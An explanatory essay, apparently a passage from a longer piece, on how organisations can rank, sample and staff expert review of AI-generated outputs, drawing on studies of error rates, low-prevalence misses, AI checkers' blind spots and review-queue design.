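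A scale like this is good enough for sorting problems into priority levels. Multiplying a grade by the number of users is riskier, because a 6 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 3. To get a single ranking score, an organisation has to convert the grades into numbers proportional to harm, for example by asking its experts how many 3s they would accept to avoid one 6.

The harm from a mistake also depends on what the user does with the output. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, which could have meant certain cells or whole rows. The assistant assumed whole rows, and the user found out when the macro had deleted all of their data. A user with a backup would have lost very little, but an expert who sees only the macro can't tell whether the user has one.

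For code, predicting the damage directly may be easier. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) describes a model that estimates how likely a code change is to cause an incident in the company's live systems. This estimate covers both the chance of a mistake and part of its consequences, since a bug in a program nobody runs won't cause an incident.

### Reliance is harder to count than views

A platform records every view of a post, but a model's answer may end up in a report, a program or another model's training data, where the developer can't track it. Early use is a workable substitute for a full count. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* simulated a review queue that ranked tweets by predicted hatefulness combined with the engagement they got in their first ten minutes. A software company could similarly count how many programs use a new piece of code on its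 first day. This would still miss an answer that one official copies into a policy affecting thousands of people.

A ranking of AI outputs should also count past uses that an expert could still put right. Meta's formula counts only a post's future views, because removing the post can't undo the views it has already had. But a mistake in a payroll program keeps underpaying people until somebody corrects it, and a clinic can call back patients who received wrong advice.

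People often use AI outputs before an expert has checked them. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests (proposed code changes) by coding agents and found that 28.3% were merged instantly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review at all. An organisation can hold outputs until somebody has reviewed them, but if its experts can check only 2%, it would have to hold the other 98% indefinitely. Holding therefore makes sense only for small categories where errors could do serious harm, such as drug doses.

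### What a chance of error can and can't cover

A calibrated estimate of an output's chance of error has to be based on checked outputs from the same model on the same kind of work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* measured how often software projects later reversed changes made by AI coding agents. Compared with human-written changes, the odds of a reversal were half as high for the best agent and 1.31 times as high for the worst. A single risk score for all AI-written code would therefore be too high for the best agent and too low for the worst.

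The score also has to predict errors, rather than something related such as review effort. The model in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* finds 69% of the changes that take the most work to review when reviewers can look at 20% of the total. That helps maintainers plan their time, but a one-line change to a password check can be quick to review and still dangerous.

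Models can check each other's work, although they share some blind spots. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had frontier models and two commercial review tools look for them. The best system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93, so running several checkers is well worth it if they don't raise too many false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

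*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that check AI-written clinical notes. None of the five kinds of remedy it tested made the models good enough at detecting omissions. It also cites a study in which doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions in AI-drafted messages to patients, about the same share as for other errors. Doctors are therefore a useful but unreliable check for omissions that the models miss.

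Some errors don't fit any type the organisation has listed. To find these, OpenAI's method starts with conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and a reasoning model then works out what went wrong. A worsening mood is the closest counterpart to a user report, but it is a weak signal on its own. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the company's rules for its models, so if 1% of other conversations contain a violation, only about 2% of these do. The signal also misses confident wrong answers that please the user.

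The biggest difference from content moderation may be that experts disagree about what is wrong. A platform can settle many disputes by changing its rules, but no company can decide by policy whether a legal argument is sound. A score of 0.5 can mean that half of such outputs contain a mistake any expert would recognise, or that half of the experts would object to this output. One reader is enough in the first case, but the second calls for several readers or a clearer standard. *Venire* (2024), a system for volunteer moderators on Reddit, predicts which cases moderators will disagree about so that a panel can decide them.

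Organisations can also measure disagreement question by question. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023) demonstrates this with synthetic data on three reviewers. It uses Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 overall but only 0.09 on one question, which suggests that the question was badly designed, a problem that retraining the reviewers wouldn't fix.

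### Should errors that are easy to fix come first?

A platform can always remove a bad post, but an expert may not be able to correct a wrong answer in the time available. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, therefore add ease of correction to the ranking score:

chance of error × ease of correction × impact ÷ cost of review

They tested it on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which they had deliberately made wrong. When only 144 answers could be reviewed, ranking by chance of error alone and ranking by the full score both selected almost entirely wrong answers. The available evidence was enough to correct about 43 answers in the first selection and about 102 in the second.

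The full score did badly on answers that overstated how widely a finding applied. Park and colleagues gave these errors an ease of 0.09 and an impact of 2, which multiply to 0.18, compared with 1 for a wrong number. Any wrong number with an estimated chance of error above 18% therefore ranked ahead of every overstatement, and in the run they broke down by error type, none of the 60 overstatements was reviewed. The full score also left more impact-weighted error unreviewed than ranking by chance of error alone did.

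These results depend on values the researchers chose, and their simulated review gave credit only for corrections. A real expert who can't correct an overstated claim can still withdraw it or add a warning. It would be better to rank by how much a review is likely to improve the outcome, whether or not the expert can supply the right answer.

### Checking 200 outputs out of 10,000

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs a week and an expert has time to check 200. She takes 160 from the top of the ranking and 40 at random from the other 9,840. She can't use the 160 to estimate the error rate in the rest, because outputs rank highly when they are likely to be wrong or harmful.

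If the random 40 contain no errors, the rest may still contain many. With an error rate of p, the chance that all 40 are correct is (1 − p)^40, which falls to 5% when p is 7.2%. She can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 7%, which could still mean about 700 wrong outputs. If she finds one error, her best estimate is 2.5%, or about 250 wrong outputs, and the upper bound rises to about 11%.

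A random sample of 300 without an error would lower the bound to about 1%, or roughly 100 outputs. She can't check 300 in a week, but combining eight weeks of random checks would give her 320. She can combine them only while the model and its uses stay much the same, so if the developer releases a new version in week five, she has to start again.

If 15% of the outputs ranked 161 to 200 are wrong, checking those would catch about six errors, whereas these 40 random checks, at an error rate of 1%, will usually catch none. Lykouris and Weng criticise setting aside a fixed share of reviewers' time for labelling, because it can't adapt to surges and can waste capacity. But their remedy, the second queue, would miss a rare, severe error in an otherwise reliable type of output, just as it would miss the coded invitation among ordinary comments. A sensible compromise is to vary the number of random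 checks with the workload but never let it fall to zero.

The expert could also sample unevenly, drawing 20 outputs from the 1,000 that people rely on most and 20 from the other 8,840. Each error she finds in the first group would count as 50 errors, and each one in the second group as 442. This gives her more information about the outputs that matter most, and the overall estimate stays unbiased because she knows each output's chance of selection.

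An expert who reviews some outputs in ranked order should also test the ranking. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) compares rankings of 26,710 language model judgments by measuring the share of errors each ranking catches at fixed review budgets from 1% to 20%. An expert who can review only 2% of outputs should compare rankings at 2%, since the ranking that catches the most errors at 20% may not catch the most at 2%.

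All these bounds assume that she recognises every error she reads. If she catches only a third of them, as the doctors did at their best, finding no errors in 40 is compatible with an error rate of about 22%.

### Experts miss more errors when errors are rare

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. On average, rarity made people demand more evidence before reporting a target, but it didn't make them worse at telling targets from other items. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices in how much more evidence they demanded.

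Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average is probably too high. The studies also tested visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. The size of the effect may be quite different for an expert reading code or legal advice, but there is no obvious reason for it to disappear.

Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports that students missed 51% of cancerous blood cells when these made up 10% of the images. Majority votes of seven students did slightly worse, because voting improves accuracy only if each voter is right more than half the time. If any one of three readers could trigger a closer look, and their mistakes were independent, misses would fall to 13%, but there would be more false alarms and three times as much reading.

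Ranking a queue changes how common errors seem to the expert reading it. In the example of 200 checks, suppose 30% of the top 160 outputs are wrong but only 1% of the rest. If the expert reads the random 40 as a separate batch, she will come across an error in only one week out of three and may come to expect none. If she reads all 200 in random order, about 24% of them are wrong. This should keep her more alert, though probably not alert enough. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, where 20% of the cells were cancerous, people whose feedback matched that rate still missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells.

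She also shouldn't see the scores before she decides. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore read the same chest X-rays twice, the second time with AI triage and AI-drafted reports. Their median time on X-rays that the software classed as normal fell from two minutes to 12 seconds. The drafts may explain much of the time saved, and the study didn't measure whether the radiologists missed more. But a random check is weak if the reviewer spends only 12 seconds on an output because software has already labelled it as fine.

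Planting known errors among the real outputs can help reviewers catch more of the real errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. When the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a T and gave feedback after each, students missed fewer Ts in the other displays. Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. In a further experiment, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones, so planting wrong numbers probably won't help an expert notice a missing warning.

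Feedback on ordinary work can strengthen reviewers' bias towards answering "nothing there". Caruso and colleagues found a stronger bias in studies that gave feedback after every answer, perhaps because it kept confirming that targets were rare. Epping and colleagues avoided this by choosing cancerous images for half of the feedback while leaving the true rate at 20%. Misses fell, but false alarms rose.

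Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers worked even better. The researchers adjusted each person's estimates using images with known answers, averaged nine estimates per image, and then adjusted the average in the same way. Without any change to the feedback, this cut the group's misses from 28% to about 9%, with false alarms of about 3%. The improvement also matters for training data, since models trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of the cancerous cells.

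Part of the problem may be boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention, which would be a reason to keep review sessions short.

### Five rules and the failures behind them

Some places in the review queue should go to items chosen at random, regardless of their ranking. TikTok said it found over 99% of the videos it removed before anyone reported them, but its internal documents recorded high miss rates for some of the worst content. User reports can't replace random checks. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* found only a weak correlation between the prevalence of violating content in random samples and confirmed user reports.

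*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food assistance payments, also supports reviewing cases that the software hasn't flagged. When the simulated AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of all of them, the number of jurisdictions that met their accuracy target fell from 21 to 17 if staff reviewed only flagged cases. It fell from 27 to 25 if they also did ordinary reviews.

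An output's rank should rise as it waits. Meta's software closed three reports about the photograph of a beaten Syrian activist after 48 hours because nobody had got to them. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated a hospital's queue with and without a limit on waiting time. These are the results for X-rays showing a collapsed lung:

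| Order of review | Average time to report | Longest time to report |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 minutes | 890 minutes |
| Ranked by AI | 36 minutes | 1,178 minutes |
| Ranked by AI, overdue X-rays first | 39 minutes | 979 minutes |

The longest wait rose because the AI missed 18% of collapsed lungs and sent them towards the back of the queue. The limit undid most of that increase and added only three minutes to the average wait. However, the simulated radiologists cleared their whole list once a day. An expert who can check only 200 of 10,000 outputs would soon have only overdue outputs at the top of her queue, and would be checking them in order of arrival again. She should apply the limit only to outputs that somebody has asked her to check, and only if she has time for all of those.

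Records should mark any output that leaves the queue without review as unreviewed, not as correct. By contrast, when Meta's software closes an appeal that nobody has read, Meta presents it as a standard decision. If 9,800 unreviewed outputs enter a training set as correct and 2% are wrong, the next model learns from 196 mistakes that look like verified answers.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrects two datasets of logical formulas, handles missing verdicts well. When the checking model's output is unreadable, the formula goes to the front of the queue for human review, because nobody knows whether it needs correcting. About 54% of these formulas were correct.

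Outputs that someone has only skimmed need their own label. Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* checked 70% of AI-drafted text on average, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. If a language model did the checking, the record should also include how often it misses defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of what such a model misses in AI agents' work, argues that developers should use the measured miss rate to correct the quality figures they report. If a checker catches a fifth of defects and raises no false alarms, a reported defect rate of 2% means a true rate of about 10%.

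When an expert overturns a model's output, related outputs should move up the queue. Users won 210 of 215 appeals over the Colombian police cartoon, but the image stayed in the bank that caused the removals. An expert who finds a wrong answer should look for its source, perhaps an outdated document or a bad instruction, and rank that source by the total reliance on everything that came from it. Correcting one of the 50,000 training labels in the first example achieves almost nothing if the instruction used to produce them is wrong.

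Finally, an organisation needs to set review capacity separately for each specialism. The Urdu newspaper's post waited in HIPO's queue, where too few reviewers could read Urdu. A hospital's model might give 5,000 answers about drugs and 5,000 about medical law each week, with a pharmacist checking 180 and a lawyer checking 20. A legal answer would then have to be in the top 0.4% of its queue to be reviewed, while a drug answer would only have to be in the top 3.6%. Makhijani and colleagues used simulations to choose Facebook's thresholds because using reviewers well depended on the settings for every market and queue. The hospital can also stop the model from answering legal questions until it has enough lawyers to check the answers, an option a platform rarely has with its users' posts.
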